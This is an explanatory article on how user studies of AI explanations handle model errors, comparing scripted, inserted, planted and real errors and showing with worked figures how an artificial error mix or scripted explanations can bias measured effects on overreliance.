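# Artificial and real model errors in user studies of AI explanations

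## Which parts of an explanation study can be artificial, and what counts as a real error?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave the output it gave. The highlighted words, similar past cases or written reasons that accompany an output for this purpose are its explanation. To find out whether explanations help, researchers run user studies: they show people a model's outputs, with explanations and without, and compare how well people tell the good outputs from the bad. Most work in the field never gets that far. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers and could confirm a test with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. (They filtered by keywords in titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some, but as they point out, even a tenfold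 undercount would only bring the share to 7%.)

In many of the studies that involve people, the researchers wrote the answers themselves, altered a model's answers, or made up the explanations, rather than showing participants the unaltered output of a working model. A study can be artificial in one of these respects and real in the others. The value of its result depends on which parts are artificial, so it helps to consider each part separately.

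### A single trial

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) describe an online study in which participants predict whether each of 15 university students will finish their degree or drop out. The idea is that likely dropouts will get extra support. For each student, the participant sees a table of grades, credits from the first two semesters, family background, tuition and debt, and makes a first choice. The AI's suggestion then appears, say "dropout", and in some versions the relevant table entries are highlighted in shades of red and green. The participant submits a final choice, which amounts to accepting or rejecting the suggestion, and gets no feedback on whether that choice was right.

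This is a decision task, because the participant makes the decision that the AI is meant to support. A proxy task is an easier substitute, such as guessing what the model will answer.

The coloured entries are a feature-based explanation: they show how much each piece of the input counted towards the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found this kind the most common. It can be local (about this student) or global (about what the model weighs in general). The other main kinds are easy to picture with the same student:

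- An example-based explanation shows a past student with a similar record who dropped out.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the change that would have flipped the answer, for instance two more passed courses in the second semester.
- A concept-based explanation appeals to something broader than a single column of the table, such as financial strain.
- A rule states a condition ("unpaid tuition and few credits: dropout"), and a written reason puts the case in ordinary prose.

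Accepting a wrong suggestion is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, ten of which use a stricter way of counting that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method leaves out every trial in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since the AI did not mislead someone who would have given the wrong answer anyway.

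By either count, overreliance can only show up where the AI's output is wrong. Spillner and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 73%, which over 15 students means eleven right suggestions and four wrong ones, so only those four can reveal overreliance. The stricter count has even fewer cases to use. Participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time, so if they did about as well on the four as on the rest, each of them had two or three chances to keep a right first choice despite a wrong suggestion. Because the measurement depends on so few errors, it matters a great deal where they came from.

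### Three ways for the result to mislead

The same study also shows how researchers can go wrong in drawing a conclusion from a set of trials. In one of its two rounds, the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions, and participants saw either no explanation or the coloured table. In the other round, they trained a model, and participants saw the explanation as a bar chart or as a longer text.

Internal validity is whether a study shows that the explanation caused the measured difference. In their pooled analysis, Spillner and colleagues estimate that people with the text explanation took about four times as long over the final choice as people with no explanation, against not quite twice as long for the coloured table. A long text takes longer to read, and that is very likely most of the story. But the text group also got suggestions from a different source than the other two groups, and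 a comparison in which both things change at once cannot separate them. (The authors present the analysis as exploratory.)

A study has construct validity if it measures what its researchers claim to measure. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the explanations to catch participants who were not taking the task seriously, and 87% of those shown it missed it. This did not mean that almost nobody had made an effort, because the instruction tested whether people read every explanation to the end, which is different from trying to get the answer right. When the researchers checked accuracy, they found that final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds.

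Ecological validity is whether the result would hold where people use the system in practice. The participants here were paid volunteers from an online platform, and no student gained or lost support because of their answers. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) raises the same concern about its own experiment, in which people checked claims about non-disclosure agreements with the help of a real language model, a fine-tuned Flan-T5. People make hypothetical decisions in a questionnaire, and they might trust the model less, choose more cautiously or not act at all if something were at stake.

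### Eight parts, each artificial or not

An explanation study has at least eight parts that researchers can take from the real world or make up: the task, the inputs, the model, its outputs, its errors, the error rate (the share of displayed outputs that are wrong), the explanation and the participants. Comparing the two rounds of the student study shows how freely these parts vary.

| Part | Scripted round | Trained-model round |
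|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict dropout; no real consequences | The same |
| Inputs | Records of real Portuguese students | The same |
| Model | None | A simple linear classifier |
| Outputs | Written in advance | Computed by the classifier |
| Errors | Decided by the researchers | Made by the classifier |
| Error rate | Fixed at 27% | Brought to the same level by limiting the training |
| Explanation | Worked out backwards from the scripted answer | Calculated from the classifier with SHAP, a standard method for feature-based explanations |
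| Participants | Paid online volunteers | The same |

Four of the rows changed from artificial to real between the rounds. The error rate was deliberately kept artificial throughout. Without adjustment, simple models made correct predictions for more than 95% of these students, so the average participant would have seen less than one error in 15 trials.

The explanation row also needs to distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect what the model actually computed, from unfaithful ones. No explanation in the scripted round could be faithful, because no model computed the answers. The researchers chose each answer first and then worked out how well each piece of data fitted it. An explanation calculated from a real model may or may not be faithful. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that methods which approximate a complex model's logic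 after the fact have raised doubts about their faithfulness. Raees and Papangelis cite 2024 work by Morrison and colleagues on cases where the output is right but its explanation is wrong, or the other way round. A researcher can therefore combine a model's real outputs with invented explanations.

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers as participants. Suh and colleagues came across many papers that recruited college students to try out tools meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts.

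The task and the outputs are the two parts that people most often run together, and "artificial study" can mean either. They are separate problems. Lai and colleagues' survey makes this easy to see, because it sorts the same papers once by task and once by type of model. Eleven of them used no actual model. Only three of those eleven had an artificial task, such as recommending medicine for aliens or estimating the number of jelly beans in a picture. The other eight put invented outputs into recognisable decisions, among them loan approval, the risk of reoffending and the diagnosis of balance disorders. The opposite combination exists too: one paper had people answer math questions with advice from properly trained models, and the survey files that task under "artificial". Replacing the jelly beans with loan applications does nothing about a scripted answer, and training a model does nothing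 about the fact that no one will get a loan. (How well proxy tasks predict results on decision tasks is a further question, with evidence of its own.)

### From invented errors to real ones

Errors need a finer scale than "artificial" and "real", because researchers can leave a model to itself to a greater or lesser degree.

With scripted output, there is no model. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a confederate of the researchers secretly played recorded answers in a fixed order, while participants believed that an autonomous AI was working through the same moral decisions alongside them. In one condition, the recordings also gave a scripted explanation, a sentence or two of philosophical justification such as an appeal to minimising harm. Researchers in human-computer interaction call this arrangement Wizard of Oz; a plainer name is simulated AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve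 Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also used simulated recommendations and explanations, in this case for parole decisions, so that the researchers could set the size and direction of the bias in each recommendation. They acknowledge that this limits how far their findings apply to real systems.

Any wrong answer in such a script is an inserted error, meaning a mistake that a person or another program wrote into an output.

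Researchers can also insert errors into genuine model output. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a researcher posing as an AI assistant watched 14 people explore a data dashboard and sent them messages. The researcher wrote some messages from scratch and based others on drafts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which the researcher checked and edited before sending. The study aimed to learn what people want from such an assistant. It did not test explanations, and the edits were not meant to introduce mistakes. But a researcher could use the same procedure to insert an error by changing one figure in a model's summary, which would leave the rest of the text in the model's own style. A wrong answer also counts as an inserted error if a language model wrote it because someone asked for a convincing wrong answer.

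Researchers can also interfere earlier, during training. For example, they could take the records of students in debt, relabel the graduates as dropouts, and train a classifier on the result. The classifier will then tend to predict dropout for a new student in debt. This is a planted fault, a flaw deliberately trained into a real model so that its later errors come from its own computation. An explanation method can be faithful to that computation, which a script lacks. Spillner and colleagues also interfered with training in the trained-model round above, restricting the classifier's training data and number of training steps to make it worse. But they did not train it to be wrong about any particular kind of student, so its mistakes are better described as the real errors of a weak model.

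The next case is a classifier that its makers trained as well as they could. The researchers run it on the whole dataset, read through its mistakes and pick four for the study. All four are real errors, but picking them by hand may make the error mix artificial. The error mix is the shares of different kinds of error among all the errors that participants see. If the researchers prefer mistakes that a careful reader could spot, which is natural when testing whether explanations help people spot mistakes, participants will get an easier set than the model's mistakes as a whole.

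Drawing the errors at random preserves the mix of errors, apart from chance variation, which can be large with only four errors. It may not preserve the error rate. If a researcher draws four students at random from the classifier's mistakes and eleven from its successes, the mix is real but the error rate is artificial. Drawing all the students at random preserves both, but with a model that is right more than 95% of the time, a participant would have to go through more than 80 students on average to see four errors.

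In live use, researchers control neither. Lai and colleagues mention work by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child maltreatment hotline, where a model helps call workers identify cases that may be high-risk. The model's errors reach the people whose job is to catch them, alongside the rest of their day's work. Scoring is difficult because the right answer may come to light months later or never.

A real error is a wrong output that a trained model produced by itself on an input nobody altered to make it fail. This excludes, for example, an error on a student record whose grades someone adjusted until the classifier's prediction changed. Errors that researchers picked or sampled qualify, as do errors in live use. Errors from a planted fault also fit this definition, but they belong in a separate category because somebody decided beforehand what the model would get wrong.

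### Why the standard classification does not settle this

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known classification of such studies, which has three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients or do a shortened part of a diagnosis. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, who may be lay people, but simplifies the task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out how the input would have to change to change the model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and instead measures a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it mentions.

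Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels sort studies by who takes part and what they do. At every level that has participants, the researcher decides where the errors come from. Application-grounded evaluation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, assumes a working model, and better identification of errors is one of the benefits they want it to measure. But a hospital study with real doctors and a real diagnostic model would count as application-grounded whether the doctors saw a random week's cases or twenty the researcher chose because the model failed on them in interesting ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for some artificial material at this level, since they call explanations written by humans an important baseline.

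At the human-grounded level they go further and write that the evaluation should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, "regardless of the correctness of the associated prediction". That is sensible if the aim is to learn whether people can follow a model. Someone who correctly predicts that the classifier will output "dropout" has understood something about it, whether or not the student drops out. It is much less helpful for learning whether people can tell when to reject an answer, because that depends on whether the prediction is correct. One of their own examples includes an inserted error. In this test for topic models (programs that sort texts by subject), participants have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version of it. A study can therefore count as human-grounded whether it contains inserted errors, real errors or no significant errors.

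### How common simulation is

Lai and colleagues list eleven Wizard of Oz papers. They give the size of their survey as over 100 papers in one place and over 80 in another, so Wizard of Oz papers make up between a tenth and a seventh of it. The surveyed papers come mostly from conferences between 2018 and 2021. The survey excludes purely formative studies, which designers run to find out what users need. Simulation is popular in those studies, as the dashboard study illustrates, so its share across all research with users was probably higher.

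Raees and Papangelis give a more recent figure for a narrower field. They searched for peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance by what people did rather than by how much they said they trusted the system, and ended up with 22. Fifteen used an actual AI system and seven, about a third, used a simulated one. The two surveys selected papers by different criteria, and 22 is a small number, so together they don't show a rise from a tenth to a third. Still, these 22 are the studies whose results depend most directly on wrong outputs, and in seven of them those outputs didn't come from an actual model.

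Both counts depend on whether a system existed. A study in which researchers trained a real model and then hand-picked its four most glaring errors is counted as "actual", and so would one with a planted fault. Participants therefore saw errors in the same mix and at the same rate as the model made them in at most 15 of these 22 studies, and quite possibly in considerably fewer.

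## Why do researchers invent a model's outputs?

Some researchers simulate a model because nobody has built it yet. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) is for designers who have to decide whether a product idea is worth pursuing before they know how accurate its model will be. The decision may depend on accuracy, since people might accept 80% from a film recommender but not from a system that diagnoses skin conditions. It may also depend on the kind of mistake. Users may forgive an app that mistakes a golden retriever for a Labrador but give up on one that mistakes the dog for a bird. When a person behind the scenes produces the model's outputs, designers can test either kind of mistake at any rate they choose.

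Jansen and Colombo built a tool for a person who simulates a model's outputs. It shows a target accuracy and offers four ways to get each item wrong: name something similar (salt for sugar), name something unrelated (a carrot), respond to the wrong part of the picture, or give no answer. Ten design students tried it on a video of someone adding ingredients to bowls. They averaged 59% accuracy when aiming for 50%, and 69% when aiming for 70%. They mostly chose similar-item errors because the others felt unnatural, which is one way simulation can bias a result.

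Lai and colleagues report much the same attractions in research on human-AI decisions: simulation saves the cost of technical development and gives full control over the model's behaviour. Researchers have used that control to set the accuracy, choose the types of error and compare styles of explanation. (The survey also warns that real model behaviour is hard to imitate, and that a poor imitation can undermine the study's validity.)

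Scripting the outputs also ensures that every participant sees the same errors. If two people each use a live model for an afternoon, one may see three obvious mistakes and the other three subtle ones, and in a small study that chance difference can be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. Recorded outputs from a real model would prevent this just as well, because they are also the same for every participant.

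### How many people it takes to see an error

If a model is right 95% of the time and each participant works through 30 cases, the average participant sees 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 errors. About 21% of participants (0.95³⁰) see no errors, and another 34% see exactly one. The researcher therefore has at most one chance to observe overreliance in more than half the participants.

Say the researcher wants 600 encounters with an error, 300 with explanations and 300 without. The number of participants this takes depends heavily on the error rate:

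| Error rate | Errors per participant in 30 cases | Participants who meet no error | Participants needed for 600 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 74% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 21% | 400 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 50% | 15 | practically none | 40 |

The drop from 400 participants to 40 somewhat overstates the saving, because 15 answers from one person tend to be similar and so carry less information than 15 from different people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the standard correction divides the 600 encounters from 40 people by 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, leaving the equivalent of 250 independent ones. The 600 encounters from 400 people are equivalent to about 520 independent encounters. Matching that at a 50% error rate would take about 84 people, so the saving is still large, but nearer fivefold than tenfold.

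The rarity of real errors matters more when participants are expensive to recruit. Researchers can afford four hundred crowd workers, but usually not four hundred doctors. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, 35 participants went through 12 patient vignettes each. Even if every vignette had come with a recommendation, a system with a 5% error rate would have given the whole group only about 21 wrong ones. The researchers instead simulated a system with 75% accuracy, so that there would be enough wrong recommendations to measure overreliance, but not so many that participants stopped trusting the system. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which tested explanations with 85 clinical participants, the researchers set accuracy at 70% for much the same reason. A 50% error rate would be more efficient in theory, but on a yes-or-no question the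 AI would be no more accurate than a coin flip, and participants might well notice.

The arithmetic is a good reason for an artificial error rate, but researchers can get one by drawing extra cases from a real model's mistakes. They need a different reason to invent the errors themselves. For example, they may want to change one property of an explanation while keeping everything else about the error the same, which is hard to do with a collection of real mistakes.

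### Making a wrong answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues needed that power for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accepted an AI's wrong answers at least as often with explanations as without them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments had been about as much work as doing the task itself. For example, following an AI's argument about a reading-comprehension question takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage, so people have little reason to check and may accept the answer. If this is right, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much less work than doing the task alone.

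The researchers tested the idea with mazes that each had four possible exits. Participants saw a suggestion from the AI and had to say which exit the path from the start led to. The mazes had 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 grids, so the researchers could increase the effort the task required without changing its nature. With four exits, a person guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no question.

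The AI was a script that was right on exactly 80% of the mazes. The researchers wanted its accuracy to be close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. If an AI is far better than the person, accepting everything it suggests is sensible, and it becomes hard to tell whether someone who does so is making a sensible choice or just not checking. The researchers also spread the wrong answers about evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern in the AI's errors.

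The main explanation was a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line always went through a wall, so the error was visible. The researchers designed it this way so that faulty or uninformative explanations wouldn't confound the results.

In the first study, with 340 crowd workers, the line made no detectable difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would in medium ones. In large mazes it reduced overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis it also raised the share of right answers.

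For the second study they kept the route and changed only its form, replacing the line with a list of steps ("left, up, right" and so on). A participant now had to trace the steps through the maze to find the wall. Overreliance was higher with the list than with the line in both medium and large mazes, and an exploratory comparison showed no difference between the list and no explanation at all. (There is a weakness here: the researchers recruited the list group afterwards and compared it with the line group from the first study, so they didn't assign people to the two at random.)

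They then did the opposite and made the mistake as obvious as they could. The line stopped at the wall for 16 new participants, and turned blue after passing through the wall for 15 others. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted a wrong suggestion. That result is striking, but the group was very small and each person saw only three wrong suggestions.

The last two studies looked at people's reasons for making an effort. When 114 participants earned 50 cents for each correct maze, they overrelied less than when they earned one cent. In the final study, 76 participants chose repeatedly between two ways of solving a maze. They could use only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or get an explanation as well for a smaller payment that went up or down with their choices. The payment at which someone became indifferent between the two options showed how much an explanation was worth to them. They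 gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for the list.

These results are consistent with one another, and it is hard to see how the researchers could have got them from a working maze-solver. It would have had to make mistakes exactly when the study needed them, each time drawing a route through a wall. Using invented outputs also limits what the results mean. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely provide such ideal explanations. With an ordinary feature-based explanation, a person often can't verify the answer from the highlighted words or pixels. The mazes were also low-stakes, and a few participants found them fun.

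Later work on language models is consistent with the idea. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment, found that explanations increased people's reliance on the answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce overreliance. An inconsistency is a little like the line through the wall, because a reader can spot it without knowing the right answer. Unlike the line, though, it doesn't always accompany a wrong answer.

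### When nobody knows the right explanation

The maze studies also relied on the researchers knowing exactly what a correct explanation would look like, which was possible because a maze's layout determines which routes are legal. Most models trained on real data have no such standard. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that real datasets therefore cannot be used to establish whether an explanation is correct.

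Their simplest example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y for the model to predict. X₂ is unrelated to Y, and X₁ equals Y − X₂. The best possible linear model adds the inputs, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. It gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, even though X₂ alone carries no information about Y. Statisticians call an input like X₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from another input. Many popular explanation methods, including SHAP, assign importance to such variables.

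A medical example shows why this can mislead people. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may use the patient's age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted could easily conclude that older patients are at greater risk. That conclusion would be false, although the highlight is faithful in one sense, since the model does use age.

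The usual checks don't catch this. One common test removes a highlighted input and measures whether the model gets worse. The model does get worse without age, so the explanation passes. Expert judgment is not enough either, because a model may have found a real pattern that no expert knows about, and the expert would then reject a correct explanation. Nobody can look up in real patient records whether age is a cause, a symptom or a correction.

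Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend testing explanation methods on data that researchers have built themselves, so that they know its structure. One group, for instance, added artificial lesions to brain scans so that they knew which part of each image was relevant. Such a test can show that a method fails, but Haufe and colleagues call passing it "only partial validation", because no set of constructed cases covers everything that happens in real data. They want theoretical analysis as well.

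This argument supports using artificial inputs, but it doesn't by itself justify an artificial model. In some of the benchmarks they describe, researchers tested real explanation methods on real neural networks. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and did without a real model too. Even a model that scores well on constructed data may rely on something other than the feature researchers built into the data, and then nobody knows the right explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues write that with a real model, they could not have separated the effect of an explanation's correctness from the effects of the model's accuracy and the reliability of the metric used to score the explanation.

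Baer and colleagues asked whether people understand a model less well when its explanations are less correct. Earlier studies had compared several real explanation methods and found no clear link, but those methods also differed in how their output looked and how complex it was. Baer and colleagues wanted to vary correctness alone.

The researchers generated wiggly curves and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place in each. The rest of the curve had bumps of a similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to pick out. A heatmap then highlighted the stretch that the "AI" had supposedly used, without showing whether the shape there was a peak or a valley. In the fully correct condition, the highlight covered the right stretch. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch, while its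 general appearance stayed the same.

Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. This is a proxy task, and guessing would give 50% accuracy on the second set. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of the highlight | Average share of right predictions | Participants who named the true pattern |
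|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The researchers detected no drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one as large as ten percentage points, or two more mistakes in 20 trials. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with both no drop and a drop of almost 15 points. This is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much.

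Participants' scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed close to guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score. Many participants didn't realise they hadn't worked it out. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group.

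So a correct explanation was not enough for more than half the people who saw one, even on a task built around it. This matters for how far the argument from Haufe and colleagues reaches. Constructed data can establish whether an explanation is correct. Whether people understand it is a separate matter, and whether they then catch a deployed model's errors is another again. The curve study couldn't address the last of these, because its simulated AI was always right and participants never had a wrong answer to reject. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately in future. (Planting a fault in a real model is another way to know part of the right explanation in advance.)

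### What kind of claim this supports

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend simplified tasks for general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure, because the researcher can then control factors such as the task's complexity. The answer to such a question is a causal claim about a mechanism under particular conditions. The mazes support the claim that showing crowd workers a route makes them accept fewer wrong answers if the maze is large, the AI is right 80% of the time and every wrong route visibly breaks the rules. The curves support the claim that shifting a highlight far enough off the relevant stretch stops people from learning to predict a simple classifier that is never wrong.

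If easier checking reduces overreliance in mazes, it may well do so elsewhere, perhaps for a radiologist or a loan officer. But someone who wants to apply the maze result to a particular hospital system first has to find out whether that system's explanations make its wrong answers easier to check, which requires the system's own errors.

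## How can invented errors bias the measured effect of an explanation?

An explanation can help people reject one kind of wrong output but make them more willing to accept another. Its average effect in a study therefore depends on which errors the participants see. Researchers who invent the errors decide this themselves, often without knowing which errors a real model would make.

### The error mix

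Sort the wrong outputs into kinds, such as misread dates or confusions between similar species, and call any one kind k. Then d(k) is the change in the chance that a person rejects a wrong output of that kind when researchers add an explanation. If people reject 40% of these errors without an explanation and 55% with one, d(k) is +15 percentage points. The kind makes up a share p(k) of the errors in real use and a share q(k) of the errors in the study. With Σ standing for the sum over all kinds:

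- The study measures Σ q(k)d(k).
- The effect in real use is Σ p(k)d(k).
- The bias is the difference between them, Σ (q(k) − p(k))d(k).

In this example with invented numbers, a system answers history questions and gives written reasons for its answers. Some of its errors are obvious slips, like a date in the wrong century. The reasons raise people's rejection of these by 30 points because they draw attention to the date. Other errors are plausible, like a date three years off, and the reasons lower rejection of these by 10 points because they sound convincing. Slips make up 80% of the errors the researchers wrote for their study, but only 20% of the errors in real use.

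| Kind of error | d(k) | Share in the study | Share in use | Contribution in the study | Contribution in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious slips | +30 | 80% | 20% | +24 | +6 |
| Plausible mistakes | −10 | 20% | 80% | −2 | −8 |
| All errors | | | | **+22** | **−2** |

The researchers would report that explanations raise the rejection of wrong answers by 22 points, but people using the system would reject slightly fewer wrong answers with explanations than without them. Recruiting more participants would make the 22-point estimate more precise without removing the bias.

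With two kinds of error, the bias is the difference between the share of slips in the study and their share among real errors, multiplied by the difference in effects, here 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. These explanations increase the rejection of errors only if slips make up more than a quarter of the errors. If the researchers had reported the two effects separately, a reader who knew the real mix could have calculated the real overall effect of −2 points. If they had left plausible mistakes out of the study, nobody could have calculated the −10-point effect for those mistakes from the data.

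(The formula covers only wrong outputs. Explanations also affect how often people accept right ones, and weighing the two against each other requires the error rate, which needs its own correction.)

### When the explanation is scripted too

So far d(k) has been a fixed number for each kind of error. But it also depends on the explanation, and a scripted explanation may affect people differently from a real one, even when the error is the same. Write d(k) for the effect of the real explanation and s(k) for the effect of the scripted one. The study then measures Σ q(k)s(k), and its total bias has two parts:

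Σ (q(k) − p(k))d(k) + Σ q(k)(s(k) − d(k))

Suppose, in the invented example, that the +30 for slips came from scripted reasons and that the system's real reasons would give only +10. The effect in use is then −6, so the study is off by 28 points. Replacing the scripted reasons with real ones would remove 16 points of this error, and then correcting the mix would remove the other 12. Correcting only the mix would give −2, which is closer but still wrong.

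Researchers don't control what a model's own explanation shows when the model makes an error. The explanation may expose the error or make it look well supported, and it can also be wrong when the answer is right. When researchers script the explanations, they decide what each one shows. In the maze experiments, for example, the line to a wrong exit always went through a wall, so participants could detect the error by checking the line.

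Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when explanations vary in this way in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They used a real bird classifier and asked 136 people, 83 of whom they classed as experts after a test, to identify 12 birds each. Participants first named the species on their own, then answered again after seeing the classifier's answer with an explanation. One group saw the three training images most similar to the bird, according to the classifier's image features. The other group saw a model-generated sentence about the bird's appearance, which might mention a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head.

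The researchers sorted the explanations by hand. They counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the classifier had named, whether or not that was the species in the picture. Each participant saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation.

When experts had identified a bird correctly and the classifier then gave wrong advice, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the similar images didn't fit that advice. They kept it only 29% of the time if all three images showed the species that the classifier had wrongly named. So when the advice was wrong, an explanation that was "correct" in the sense of matching the advice was more harmful. When the advice was right, however, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 26 percentage points less often if the images didn't fit the advice.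 Among experts the gap was 16 points, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.10).

Some of the classifier's explanations would be hard to invent. It misclassified one Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, but the three most similar training images all showed Tennessee Warblers, so a participant who compared the pictures had good evidence for the right answer. A researcher scripting an explanation for "Orange-crowned Warbler" would probably have chosen three pictures of Orange-crowned Warblers. In that situation, experts kept their right answer only 29% of the time.

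Morrison and colleagues had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so their figures don't give d(k) directly. The gap between 57% and 29% also can't be attributed to the images alone, because the birds differed too. If a bird's three closest matches all belong to the wrong species, it probably does look like that species, so experts may have accepted the wrong advice partly because the bird was hard to identify. This would be a flaw in a study meant to isolate one cause, but it also happens in practice, where the inputs that confuse a model can produce the most convincing explanations for its mistake. A researcher who writes errors and explanations separately loses that connection.

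Genuine model outputs can also bias the measured effect if researchers choose them so that correct explanations always accompany right answers and incorrect explanations always accompany wrong ones. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 participants each saw four right and four wrong answers paired this way, so anyone who noticed a flaw in an explanation could safely reject the answer. Outside the study, doing this would also lead people to reject right answers that came with bad explanations.

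Bad explanations may also do harm that doesn't show up in how many errors people reject. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Those who got incorrect explanations did worse while using the AI and were also less able to do the task on their own afterwards.

### What people need to know to use an explanation

An explanation rarely states that the answer is wrong. Someone has to notice a conflict between the explanation and something they already believe. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies. They found three kinds of intuition that led people to override the AI:

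- Some people had a strong opinion about the outcome and simply disagreed with the AI.
- Others had an opinion about the features. They saw what the model had relied on and thought it was poor evidence.
- People also had ideas about the AI's limits and recognised a case in which it was likely to be unreliable.

People's opinions about features matter most when the explanation highlights words or table entries. As Chen and colleagues explain, drawing on earlier theoretical work, such highlights can only show how the model decides. People have to know for themselves how the decision should be made, including which features are relevant and in which direction they should count. In the student dropout task, if a script highlights a student's ID number as the reason for "dropout", almost anyone will object. A trained classifier is more likely to go wrong by giving too much weight to something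 sensible, like a few failed courses in the first semester. The participant then sees a good reason and accepts the wrong answer. So d(k) could easily be positive for the scripted error and negative for the real one, even though both are shown with highlights.

In the think-aloud study, feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based explanations reduced it. People who had example-based explanations also did better than either people or the AI alone. These explanations showed two similar training cases with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, so participants could see whether the AI had got a similar case wrong. A scripted AI has no record of past predictions, so the researchers would have to invent its past mistakes as well, and their choices would determine how strong a warning participants got.

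The study was small and most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, so the numbers are less informative than the reasons people gave. The ranking of the two types isn't settled either, since Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which examples did worse than highlighted features.

### Whether people find the same cases hard

Real models sometimes fail on the same images that people do. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists bird images that confused both. One classifier labelled California Gulls as Western Gulls, and 21 users failed to reject the answer. Another labelled a Forster's Tern as a Common Tern, and 17 users accepted it. Users saw explanations for these images but mostly couldn't use them to catch the errors. The list contains only images on which users did very badly, so it doesn't show how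 common such errors are.

Models also fail on tasks people find easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, call this the "jagged frontier" and mention work from 2023 and 2024 on language models that miscounted the letters in common words. The next model may not make these particular errors, but a researcher still has to decide whether to put invented errors in easy or hard cases.

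Invented errors that are too easy or too hard to spot could bias the result in either direction. If people already reject 95% of glaring errors without help, an explanation can add at most 5 percentage points, so a study that uses such errors may underestimate how useful explanations are. If nobody can tell similar gull species apart, there is more room for improvement, but the explanation may give people nothing they can use. The largest gains probably come from errors that people miss at first glance but recognise once someone points them out. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, suggests that researchers could design tasks so that people do well where the AI tends to fail. This gives the person and the AI the best chance of doing better together than either would alone, but the result won't apply to a system whose errors are on cases that people also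 find hard, such as the gulls.

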